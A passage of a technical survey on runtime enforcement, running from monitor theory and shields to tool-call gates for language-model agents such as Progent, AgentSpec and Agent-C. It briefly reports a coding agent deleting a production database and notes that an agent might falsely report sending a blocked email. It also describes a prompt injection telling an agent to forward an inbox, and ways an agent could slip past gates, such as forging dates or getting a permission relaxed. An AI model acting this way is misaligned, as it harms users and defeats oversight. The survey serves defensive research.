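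A more serious limit is what a monitor can compute. In 2000, Mahesh Viswanathan added the condition that the monitor's test must be decidable on finite traces, which means that some procedure always finishes with the right answer. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate the need for this condition with the policy that a program must eventually finish. In their model, the first event of every run contains the program's code. If the test did not have to be decidable, a monitor could examine the code, determine that the program would never finish, and reject it immediately. The policy therefore meets all three of Schneider's conditions. But Viswanathan's condition excludes it, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish, which is known as the halting problem.

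The remaining policies are those for which a procedure could search through a program's finite runs and stop when it finds a violation. If no run violates the policy, the search never ends. A static checker, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, must finish in both cases, so it can enforce fewer policies. For example, no static checker can determine for every program whether it will ever overwrite a disk's boot sector, the part from which the computer starts. A monitor can block a program when it is about to overwrite that sector.

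Hamlen and colleagues found that even this class was too large, because its definition left out what the monitor can do about a violation. A monitor that can only terminate programs can't enforce a policy that forbids termination. It also can't enforce the rule that every program must write a log entry before it ends, because stopping a program before it writes the entry would break the rule.

Their other example is a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program declares that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another. The policy is that no program uses the resource after declaring that it has finished. A monitor could watch for a forbidden use, but by then the second program may already have the resource. To act in time, the monitor would have to block the false declaration, which means predicting whether the program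 will use the resource again. For arbitrary programs, that is as hard as the halting problem. Testing for a forbidden use and testing for a false declaration classify the same programs as compliant, so a definition based only on which programs comply can't distinguish the test that lets the monitor act in time from the one that may be too late.

### Actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent

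Time limits are similarly hard to enforce by blocking. "Nobody waits longer than 30 seconds" is a safety property, and a monitor with a clock can detect exactly when it is violated. But the violation happens when the clock passes 30 seconds, and the monitor can't stop the clock. Stopping the program wouldn't help the person waiting, but it would enforce a limit of 30 program steps, as Schneider noted, because the count would stop too.

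*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), incorporated into the theory the distinction between controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, and actions it can only observe. Clock ticks are only observable. So are many administrative actions, such as giving a user a new role, if they happen outside the part of the system that the monitor controls.

Two policies with time limits illustrate what a monitor can and can't enforce by blocking. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can enforce the policy by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the trace is still acceptable, because the delivery may come before the next tick. If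 the fourth tick comes first, the policy is violated, and the monitor can't block the tick. The monitor could avoid the violation by refusing the request, but then it would also refuse requests that would have led to punctual deliveries, so it would not be transparent.

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a policy, soundly and transparently, exactly when three conditions hold:

- Every violation happens at a controllable action, and nothing afterwards can repair it.
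- A procedure can decide, for every finite trace, whether some compliant run begins with it.
- The empty trace is acceptable, so the system does not start out in violation.

Unlike Schneider's conditions, these are sufficient as well as necessary. They also show why blocking alone can't enforce a deadline on the office assistant's replies to customers. A monitor can raise an alarm when a reply is late, but a gate that only blocks actions can't write the reply.

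For a policy written as a finite automaton, a program can check in advance whether the policy is enforceable. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input. For a policy written in temporal logic with time limits, the memory needed can grow exponentially.

No general check exists for pushdown automata, which also have a stack, a store that returns the most recent item first. One policy that needs a stack is "after a failure, undo all earlier actions in reverse order before doing anything else". A monitor can enforce this policy if it can prevent failures. If it can only observe them, it cannot stop a second failure during the undoing from breaking the policy.

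### What a gate on tool calls can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents that use tools. The program in the earlier theory produced events from a fixed list, whereas an agent's calls contain recipients, amounts and text of unlimited variety. Many of the calls also have effects that nobody can reverse. Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies:

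- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- The total it transfers to any one recipient in a day must not exceed a fixed cap.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

Ray's gate has a finite set of states, a limited number of registers that can each store a value such as a user's name, and counters. It can keep a separate counter for each key, such as a recipient or a combination of recipient and day. Some policies also depend on questions that the gate can't answer with these alone, such as whether an email contains personal data. For the theorem, Ray assumes an oracle, a hypothetical component that always answers a fixed list of such questions correctly.

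Under this assumption, a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's states, registers and counters can recognize which traces are still acceptable. (Ray excludes policies that no run could satisfy.) One half of the proof constructs such a gate, which uses its memory to track the trace and refuses any call that would make the trace violate the policy. This gate blocks every violation and doesn't interfere with compliant runs.

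A gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to allow it, because "pay, then confirm" complies with the rule and a transparent gate doesn't interfere with compliant runs. If the agent then never confirms, it has broken the rule, and the payment has already gone through.

The same happens with any policy that is not a safety property. At least one run violates such a policy even though, after every step, it could still have continued in a way that complied. Transparency therefore requires the gate to allow each next action, so the gate allows the whole violating run. Letting the gate decide partly at random or replace one call with another does not help. An edit automaton, a monitor that can hold actions back and release them later, could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives,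 but Ray's gate must decide on each call when the agent makes it.

The daily cap and the revocation rule need no oracle. For the cap, the gate keeps one counter for each combination of recipient and day. When the assistant proposes to transfer an amount *v*, the gate checks whether

amount already sent to this recipient today + *v* ≤ cap

The revocation rule needs a single bit. With a cap of $500, a run might look like this:

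| Proposed call | Already sent to this recipient that day | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: transfer $300 to supplier A | $0 | Allow |
| Monday: transfer $250 to supplier A | $300 | Block, since the total would be $550 |
| Monday: transfer $200 to supplier A | $300 | Allow |
| Monday: transfer $400 to supplier B | $0 | Allow |
| Tuesday: transfer $100 to supplier A | $0 | Allow |
| Tuesday, after the user revokes access: email supplier B | Not relevant | Block |

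The second transfer does not count toward the total, because the gate records only calls that took effect. Supplier A gets a new counter on Tuesday, so the gate never has to reset the old one. The date must come from a trusted clock, since an agent that could supply its own date could start a new counter whenever it reached the cap.

In the terms of Basin and colleagues, the gate can observe midnight and the user's decision to revoke access, but it cannot control them. It can still enforce both policies because it controls transfers and messages, the only actions that can violate them.

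Part of the policy on personal data is easy to check. Code can look up whether the recipient is on the approved list and search the text for something that looks like a bank account number. But a phrase like "the new accountant who was off sick in March" may identify a person to anyone who works in the office, and no pattern will catch every such phrase.

In practice, a judge (a language model that returns a verdict or score) has to replace the oracle, and it makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly reports that an email contains no personal data, a gate that applies the policy perfectly will still send the email. Ray's guarantee therefore covers only the gate's logic, and he analyzes the judge's errors separately, using statistics.

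The theorem also assumes that a blocked call has no effect. A real block takes time, and the agent may notice it and try something else. The gate remains sound, because the proof covers every sequence of proposals, including those the agent makes in response to earlier blocks. But the theorem does not show whether the agent will still finish its task.

### Whether a rule can ever fire

A policy's author can mistakenly write a rule that has no effect, such as one with two conditions that can never hold together. The gate would then enforce the rule correctly but never block anything because of it. A tool that warns of this before the policy goes into service would be useful, and Ray examines when such a tool is possible.

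If the policy language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no tool can give the right answer for every policy. Ray's proof uses two-counter Minsky machines, a very simple kind of computer whose programs have three kinds of instructions. The first adds 1 to a counter and goes to a given instruction. The second tests whether a counter is zero. If it is, the machine goes to one instruction; otherwise, it subtracts 1 from the counter and goes to a different one. The third halts the machine. No procedure can decide for every such machine whether it will halt.

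Ray turns any such machine into a policy with two kinds of events, "tick" and "safe". At each tick, the policy's automaton carries out the machine's next instruction, and reaching the halt instruction counts as a violation. A "safe" event before that point ends the simulation and permits everything from then on. The policy can fire only if the machine halts, so a tool that could always tell whether a policy can fire would solve the halting problem for these machines.

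Enforcing the same policy is easy. At each tick, the gate carries out one instruction and checks whether it has reached the halt. It only has to check one step ahead in a single run, whereas the tool would have to check runs of every length.

Ray then describes a restricted language for which such a tool does exist. Its rules can compare stored values for equality, for example to check that the user requesting a file is the one who logged in. Counters can only increase. Each test may compare one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number but not with another counter. Where a policy keeps a record for each key, a call may read and change only the record for the key it names. A policy can combine several components of these kinds, but no component may depend on another's state.

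These restrictions reduce infinitely many possibilities to a finite number. With a cap of $500 and transfers in whole dollars, all totals above $500 are equivalent, because counters never go down and the rule treats those totals the same. The tool therefore needs only 502 values for a counter: 0 to 500 and "more than 500". It also needs to consider only one recipient, because the recipients' records are independent. A run that breaks the cap for one recipient would still break it without the calls that concern the others.

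The remaining search is finite, and Ray proves that it is in PSPACE. It can still take a long time, because each digit added to the cap barely lengthens the rule but gives the counter about ten times as many values. Enforcing the rule while the agent runs takes much less computation. The gate looks up one record per call, and its storage grows in proportion to the number of keys it has encountered.

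The language can express the daily cap, the revocation rule, limits on how often an agent may call a tool, and the requirement to log in before opening a file. It can't express the rule that an assistant must never issue more refunds than there have been purchases, because that rule compares two counters. Allowing such comparisons in general would bring back the original problem, because two counters that only go up can represent one that goes up and down. One counts additions and the other counts subtractions, and the represented counter is zero whenever the two are equal.

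## Interventions other than blocking

A monitor that must allow or refuse each event immediately can enforce only safety properties. Other monitors can drop an event and let the run continue, delay it, add an event that the program left out, or replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Delaying events makes more policies enforceable. Replacing unsafe actions matters most for systems such as cars and traffic lights, which can't simply stop.

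### Four ways to edit a run

Schneider's security automaton accepts or rejects the program's steps. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, instead described a monitor as a transformer, which takes in the events that the program attempts and puts out the events that actually take effect. They compared four kinds:

| Automaton | What it can do | Example policy | How it enforces the policy |
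|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Let an event through or end the run | No outside email after reading a confidential file | Ends the run before the email |
| Suppression | Also drop single events | Users must log in with authentication | Drops any login without authentication |
| Insertion | Let events through, add events or end the run | Cable car passengers must show a ticket, before or after boarding | Adds "show ticket to driver" before boarding if nobody has seen the ticket |
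| Edit | Both drop and add events | Customers must pay for the apples they take | Holds back one half of the sale until the other half arrives, then puts out both |

Dropping the plain login enforces the login policy because the system in this example treats a plain login followed by an authenticated one as equivalent to the authenticated login alone. The drop does no harm if the user then authenticates, and it prevents a violation if the user doesn't. A truncation automaton can't enforce this policy. If it lets the plain login through, the run may end there and violate the policy. If it halts the run, it cuts off a user who was about to authenticate. Adding an authenticated login wouldn't work either, because the user might then log in again, and the system doesn't treat two authenticated logins as equivalent to one.

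### Soundness and transparency in formal terms

Let σ be the sequence of events that the program attempts and τ the sequence that the monitor puts out. P(σ) means that σ satisfies the policy. The two standard guarantees are then:

- **Soundness:** P(τ) is true for every σ.
- **Transparency:** if P(σ) is true, then τ ≅ σ.

The symbol ≅ means "equivalent to", and its exact meaning depends on the system. Closing a file twice may be equivalent to closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter. The only restriction is that the policy must not distinguish between equivalent runs.

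Ligatti and colleagues say that a monitor *effectively* enforces a policy if it is sound and transparent. *Precise* enforcement also requires the monitor to output each event of an acceptable run unchanged before it processes the next one.

If the program may attempt any sequence of events, all four automata can precisely enforce the same policies, which are the safety properties. None can precisely enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment because, as with Ray's gate, the monitor has to let the payment through before it can determine whether a confirmation will come. The ability to drop or add events doesn't change that. Edit automata therefore get their extra power from being allowed to lag behind the program or to output a different but equivalent run.

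### Holding a payment until its confirmation

An edit automaton can effectively enforce the payment rule. It holds back each payment and everything after it, and releases them all when the confirmation arrives. Suppose an accounting program pays two suppliers but crashes before the second confirmation:

| | The program attempts | The monitor releases | Still held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open an invoice | Open the invoice | Nothing |
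| 2 | Pay supplier A | Nothing | Payment to A |
| 3 | Write a note in the ledger | Nothing | Payment to A, note |
| 4 | Confirm | Payment to A, note, confirmation | Nothing |
| 5 | Pay supplier B | Nothing | Payment to B |
| 6 | (The program crashes) | Nothing | Payment to B |

The second payment never takes effect, so the released events satisfy the rule. If the program had confirmed that payment too, the monitor would have released all the events in their original order.

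The rule is not a safety property, because the program's trace violates it after event 2 and satisfies it again after event 4. The edit automaton keeps the unconfirmed payment from taking effect, so outside observers never see the violation.

Event 3 has to wait only because this version of the monitor preserves the exact order. If the note doesn't depend on the payment, a looser definition of equivalence would let the monitor write it at once. The automaton for the apple market does this when a customer pays first, letting the customer keep browsing and then outputting the payment and the apples together at the end. If a customer takes apples and doesn't pay immediately, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the sale.

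Ligatti and colleagues proved that, when every run ends, an edit automaton can effectively enforce any policy that a procedure can check on finite traces, as long as the policy accepts a run with no events. The monitor withholds all events until the trace satisfies the policy. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the definition allows a monitor to withhold a day's work until the evening.

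*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the theory to infinite runs, since servers and operating systems may run indefinitely. It showed that edit automata can enforce infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The payment rule is a renewal property because the run so far becomes acceptable again each time a confirmation clears all earlier payments. Every safety property is also a renewal property.

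The rule stops being a renewal property if each payment needs its own numbered confirmation. A program could then attempt "pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2" and so on forever. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always unconfirmed, so a monitor that waits until all are confirmed never releases anything. Ligatti and colleagues described the same pattern in programs that open and close files or other resources. With only one resource, openings can't overlap, and an edit automaton can enforce the rule that the program eventually closes whatever it opens.

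### Payments that a monitor cannot hold

While it holds the payment, the monitor has to report to the program that the payment has gone through. This fails if the program needs the payment's result. Suppose the bank returns a reference number for each payment, and the confirmation must quote it. The program needs the number to send the confirmation, but the monitor releases the payment only after the confirmation, so the run is stuck. If the monitor made up a number, the confirmation would refer to a payment that the bank has no record of. For this reason, Ligatti and colleagues consider precise enforcement the right standard for many interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue.

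They give email as another example. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and let the program handle the reply before deciding whether to really send it, because nobody will reply to an email they haven't received. Delay can also change what an action does. For example, a held payment may miss its due date. A monitor may also be unable to add an event that the policy requires, for instance because it lacks the secret key needed to sign a confirmation.

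In other cases the monitor can't withhold the payment, for example because the program connects directly to the bank and the monitor only receives a copy of the traffic. Basin and colleagues would call such a payment an observable action but not a controllable one.

### Using a model of the program

The monitors discussed so far have no information about what the program might do next. A monitor that can rule out some runs in advance can enforce more policies. Ligatti and colleagues describe a system in which every program acquires a resource, uses it up to twice and releases it. If the operators then want to limit programs to one use, a truncation automaton has to end the run at the second use, leaving the resource unreleased. A suppression automaton can drop the second use and let the release through, because a release always follows.

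Srinivas Pinisetty and colleagues developed this idea into predictive runtime enforcement. Their enforcer has a model of the program, a set of runs the program might produce. When an event arrives, the enforcer checks every continuation the model allows. If all of them lead to an acceptable trace, it releases the event immediately, even if the trace so far violates the policy. Otherwise it holds the event.

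In the payment example, the program might confirm after paying in every run the model allows. The enforcer can then release each payment at once, so the program gets the bank's reference number in time to write the confirmation. If the model also allows runs that end without a confirmation, the enforcer has to hold the payment as before. If the model allows every possible run, predictive enforcement works the same as ordinary enforcement.

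The guarantee depends on the model including everything the program can do. Event 6 in the accounting run was a crash, and a model derived from the program's code might omit crashes. With such a model, the enforcer would have released the second payment, and no confirmation would have followed.

Models can also let monitors that only report give earlier warnings. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) tested a predictive monitor on a simulated rover mission. After the rover detected hazardous radiation, the monitor reported that two of the mission's required properties could no longer hold. This warning came two events before the mission was aborted and might leave time to intervene, although the monitor doesn't intervene itself. Monitoring averaged 1.84 milliseconds per event over 27 runs.

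### Shields that correct an output

A traffic light controller has to show a signal at every moment, so its monitor can't hold an output back or halt the run. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addressed such systems with a shield, which reads the controller's inputs and outputs and, in the same time step, replaces any output that would lead to a violation. An algorithm builds the shield from the safety rules alone, without analyzing the controller, which may be too complex to verify or come from a supplier who keeps the code secret.

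Their example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, with three rules. The two roads must never both have green. Both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. And green may pass from one road to the other only after a step in which both have red. The researchers planted two bugs in a controller and ran it with the shield attached. These are the steps around the two errors:

| Step | Emergency vehicle? | Controller's output (highway, farm road) | Shield's output |
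|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | Red, green | Red, green |
| 7 | No | Green, red | Red, red |
| 8 | No | Green, red | Green, red |
| 12 | Yes | Red, green | Red, red |

At step 7, the controller switched green directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield could have satisfied the rules by leaving the farm road green for another step, but then it would also have had to correct the controller's output at step 8. Instead, it showed red to both roads, which made the controller's next output legal, so one correction was enough. The only other output it changed in the run was at step 12. The tool generated this shield in a fraction of a second, and the circuit needs only 5 one-bit memory cells and 41 logic gates.

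Shields were harder to produce for larger sets of rules. For a component that decides which device may use a shared data connection, the tool failed to produce a shield within an hour for three of the nine sets of rules the researchers tried. They argue that the critical rules of a real system are usually few and simple.

A test on the same kind of component shows a side effect of replacing outputs. The component signaled the start of a data transfer too early, and the shield suppressed the signal. The component received no notice of the correction, so it carried on as if the transfer had begun and started no other until that one would have finished. The rule held throughout, but the correction led to some idle time.

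### Shields for learned controllers

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Errors can be harmful if the program controls a physical machine, and a rule may become impossible to keep long before the program breaks it. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake while it still has room to stop.

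Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in per second, and 0 to 1 liter flows out at all times. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The controller tries to learn how to save energy, and the shield works out how close to the limits it may go:

- Opening the valve at 93 liters is safe, because at most 3 × 2 = 6 liters can flow in before it may close again, giving 99. At 94 liters, the level could reach 100.
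- Closing the valve at 4 liters is safe, because at most 3 × 1 = 3 liters can flow out before it may open again, leaving 1. At 3 liters, the tank could run dry.

An algorithm finds these limits by treating the problem as a game. In each round, an opponent picks any water level consistent with the known flow rates, and the controller then sets the valve. The algorithm identifies the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another of these states. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

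The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Replacement also works for a trained controller that has no information about the shield. However, if the shield always corrects a learner's mistakes, the learner may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive around a block. With a shield, the car never crashed and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, a shield prevented all violations of two rules about when a submarine may or must surface, without changing the learner's performance.

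These guarantees depend on a correct description of the environment. If 3 liters per second could flow into the tank, opening the valve at 93 liters could bring the level to 102. The description can be rough, but somebody has to supply it, which the researchers call the method's main downside.

Recent work has made shields easier to build and less rigid. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to generate the model automatically for a family of simple grid worlds, so a user can add a shield to an ordinary training script without writing or reading a model. In one of these worlds, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. It may slip whatever it does, so the shield uses a threshold for the probability of ending up in the lava instead of trying to rule it out. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) also deals with environments in which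 the same action can have different outcomes. In 2025, Feng, Zhu and colleagues presented adaptive shields, which start out cautious and allow more as the system learns about its surroundings.

### Handing control to a simpler system

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces the whole controller instead of a single action. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. The complex controller normally runs the system. The switch gives control to the simple one when the system is about to leave the region from which the simple one can still keep it safe.

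For the water tank, the simple controller might open the valve at 30 liters and close it at 70, ignoring energy use. The learned controller could use any valve setting until the level came close to a limit. The simple controller would then take over and bring the level back toward the middle before returning control to the learned controller. A shield would change only the unsafe valve settings and leave the learned controller in control throughout.

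Simplex needs no search through a game, but it needs a trusted controller that works. It also loses more performance than a shield, because the simple controller keeps control until the system has recovered. Simplex may still be the better choice if the complex controller has failed completely, since a shield would have to correct that controller at nearly every step.

### Replacement and staging for AI agents

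An agent based on a language model usually reads the result of each tool call before choosing the next one, so a monitor that holds back a payment has to return a substitute result. If it returns "paid", the agent may tell a supplier that the money is on its way. An accurate message such as "held until you confirm" works if the agent can confirm without knowing the payment's outcome. If the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number, the agent can't send it until the payment runs, and is stuck as the accounting program was. The monitor doesn't need a substitute result when the agent requests the payment and the confirmation in the same batch, because it can check that both are there before running either.

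Replacement is easier to apply to agents. When the office assistant tries to email a merger plan to an outsider, a gate can save the message as a draft for the employee to review. This doesn't make more policies enforceable, but Ray shows that it can make the agent more useful than blocking alone would. He requires the replacement to be acceptable after any acceptable trace. The gate should also notify the agent of the change, or the assistant may report that it sent the email.

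An office gate also has an easier task than a shield for a car, because in Ray's model refusing a call never violates a safety property. The gate can wait until the agent proposes the violating call and refuse it then, without predicting the agent's later actions. An agent that drives a vehicle or controls a valve would still need a shield that plans ahead.

Some tools let an agent take a reversible step and get a real result. A database can apply changes provisionally and undo them later, and an agent can edit a copy of a document before anyone replaces the original. With card payments, the bank often reserves the money first and returns a code, and the merchant collects the money later. A monitor could let the agent make the reservation and use the code in its confirmation, and then collect the money only if the confirmation arrives. This solves the problem of the missing reference number,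 but only because the monitor can cancel the reservation.

The same approach would have suited PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the production database with one call. If the cloud provider had offered delayed deletion, a gate could have replaced the call with a request to delete the database in a week. The agent would have received an immediate and truthful answer, and the founder would have had seven days to cancel the deletion.

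## Rules that check an agent's tool calls

A gate that turns an immediate deletion into a delayed one needs to change only one step in an agent's loop, as Shi, He and colleagues explain in *Progent* (2025). When the model proposes a call *c*, the environment runs *P*(*c*) instead, where *P* is the gate. If the policy allows the call, *P*(*c*) is *c* itself. Otherwise it is a substitute, usually an error message that the model receives in place of a result.

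Every gate receives the tool's name and arguments, and some also read the history of the run or the company's records. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". They tested such gates on simulated airline customer service. The airline's cancellation tool checks only that a reservation exists before cancelling it, so it can make cancellations that the fare rules forbid. Of the failures by GPT-4o-mini, a small model, 78 percent left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

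Their gate for cancellations looks up the fare, the booking time, the insurance and any flights already taken, then rejects ineligible requests and gives the reason. It would add little if the cancellation tool already made these checks. If a gate crashes, their software allows the call, which avoids false blocks but may miss violations.

### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In their first example, a user asks an assistant to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a call to the transfer tool, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. The office policy from the first section could look like this:

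```
rule @no_outside_email_after_confidential_file
trigger
    SendEmail
check
    confidential_file_read
    !recipient_is_internal
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the rule fires only if every line under "check" is true. In the office run, that first happens at the outside email with the merger plan, so AgentSpec stops the run there.

Each line under "check" names a Python function that somebody has to write. One function here looks up the recipient in the company's directory, and the other searches the run so far for a confidential file. AgentSpec passes the run to these functions, so a rule can depend on earlier events. But unlike temporal logic, its language has no operators for "before" or "after", so a reader can't tell from the rule alone whether the order is checked correctly.

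A rule can respond in four ways:

- **stop** ends the run, like Schneider's automaton.
- **user_inspection** pauses the run and lets the user decide.
- **invoke_action** runs an action chosen in advance, such as saving the email as a draft.
- **llm_self_examine** informs the model of the violation and has it plan another step.

AgentSpec runs on LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. It can intervene before an action, after the action's result arrives, and when the agent finishes. A rule that runs when the agent finishes could file a missing copy of a customer email, which a check that only blocks calls can't do.

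### Tests on code, household tasks and driving

Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 percent. The paper's headline figure is over 90 percent, which matches the counts (333 of 364) if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Of the other 31 programs that the rules did not flag, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program can reveal a secret indirectly, for example through how long it takes to run.

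The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. Every instruction in this test was risky, so the result doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

The second test used a simulated household robot and ten kinds of hazard. Without rules, the robot completed between 0 percent (spills) and 79 percent (breaking or dropping things) of the hazardous tasks in each category. With rules, it completed none of them, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet.

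In the third test, AgentSpec kept a simulated self-driving car within the rules in all eight scenarios. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both the scenarios and the rules came from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing these same violations. The car's software, Apollo, also doesn't use a language model.

Evaluating the conditions took little time, an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs lasted 9.82 seconds. These figures leave out the time a user needs to answer a question or a model needs to reconsider its plan.

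### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, write the rules. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, three sample rules and, for code and household tasks, a tenth of the risky cases. Its rules flagged 87 percent of the risky code it had not been given and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

The household result is harder to interpret because the paper describes one of its figures in two conflicting ways. It reports a precision of 95.56 percent, which is normally the share of blocked tasks that were really hazardous, and a recall of 70.96 percent, the share of hazardous tasks that the rules blocked. By that account, the rules would have missed about 29 percent of hazardous tasks. Elsewhere the paper gives 95.56 percent as the share of hazardous cases blocked, which would mean the rules missed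 about 4 percent.

Many of the mistakes came from rules that were too narrow or too broad. o1's rules protected the configuration files that appeared in its examples but not similar ones. A rule against heating unsuitable objects did not cover a kettle full of wine. Another rule banned all pouring, so the robot could not have watered a plant. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

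### Progent: a list of permissions for each task

When no rule matches a tool call, AgentSpec allows the call and Progent blocks it. A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example that the agent may send Slack messages only to Alice. If one rule allows a call and another forbids it, Progent blocks the call.

A single list of permissions would have to be very broad to serve every task, since some users really do want to email strangers. Progent therefore has a language model write a new list for each request and update it as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email:

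1. The first list allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding permissions to read messages, look up the account and post.
3. The agent finds that the account name is "alice", and the model narrows the last permission to posts addressed to alice.
4. One of the recent messages contains a prompt injection asking the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model that writes the list, it may propose adding permission to send email.

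The updates at steps 2 and 4 both add permissions because of something the agent has read, though only one serves the user. Progent doesn't try to distinguish them. It only separates updates that add permissions from those that don't. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that list *P* allows, a new list *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, searches for a call that the new list allows and the old one doesn't. If it finds one, the update needs approval. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink, even if an attacker controls everything the agent reads.

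Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent.

The solver's guarantee contributed little to these results, because the tests simulated a careless user who approved every new permission. The results mainly show that GPT-4o wrote good lists. With the initial list and no updates, 2.5 percent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. None succeeded when a human reviewed the initial list and every added permission. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval, so the review would not have been much work.

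*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its constraints. The solver catches such an update, but a person can still approve it by mistake.

### Agent-C: rules about the order of calls

Progent's rules apply to one call at a time. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can state which calls must come before or after others. For example, one rule for an online shop lets the agent retrieve an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer.

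In one test, a customer asked to return a camera. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether actions comply with written policies, retrieved and disclosed the order without first identifying the customer. Agent-C rejects the call to retrieve the order and steers the agent's model toward looking up the customer first.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C combines the call, the rules and the trace into a logical formula. A solver determines whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. If the model's weights are available, Agent-C can go back to the point where the model chose the tool and make the rejected choice less likely. With commercial models, it has to resend the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failures, the agent receives an error message.

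Agent-C allows a call if it has at least one acceptable continuation, so a rule such as "after opening a file, close it" never blocks the opening. If the agent tries to finish while the file is still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error but doesn't close the file. Ray's theorem about payments and confirmations describes the same limit.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. With the policies only in its prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 93 percent of the ordinary shop tasks and 70 percent of the airline tasks. With Agent-C, it followed them in all of these tasks. In 17 shop tasks with a malicious customer, Agent-C reduced the rate at which the model carried out the harmful request from 29 percent to zero.

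With a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 84 percent compliance on the ordinary shop tasks and Agent-C reached 100 percent. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems. AgentSpec's conditions can be any Python function, so part of the gap may come from how the team translated the policies into rules. Agent-C was slower, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without a gate.

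### ProbGuard: acting on a forecast

Agent-C intervenes only when a proposed call would leave no acceptable way to continue. ProbGuard, called Pro2Guard in an earlier version, intervenes when the agent might break a rule but could still avoid doing so. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that puts water on to boil and then goes to fetch a package. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. It is allowed to turn on the stove and leave the room, but after nine minutes it may be too far away to get back in time.

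ProbGuard represents each moment as a state, which is a combination of a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In this example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off has a 31/184 chance (about 17 percent) of turning the stove on next.

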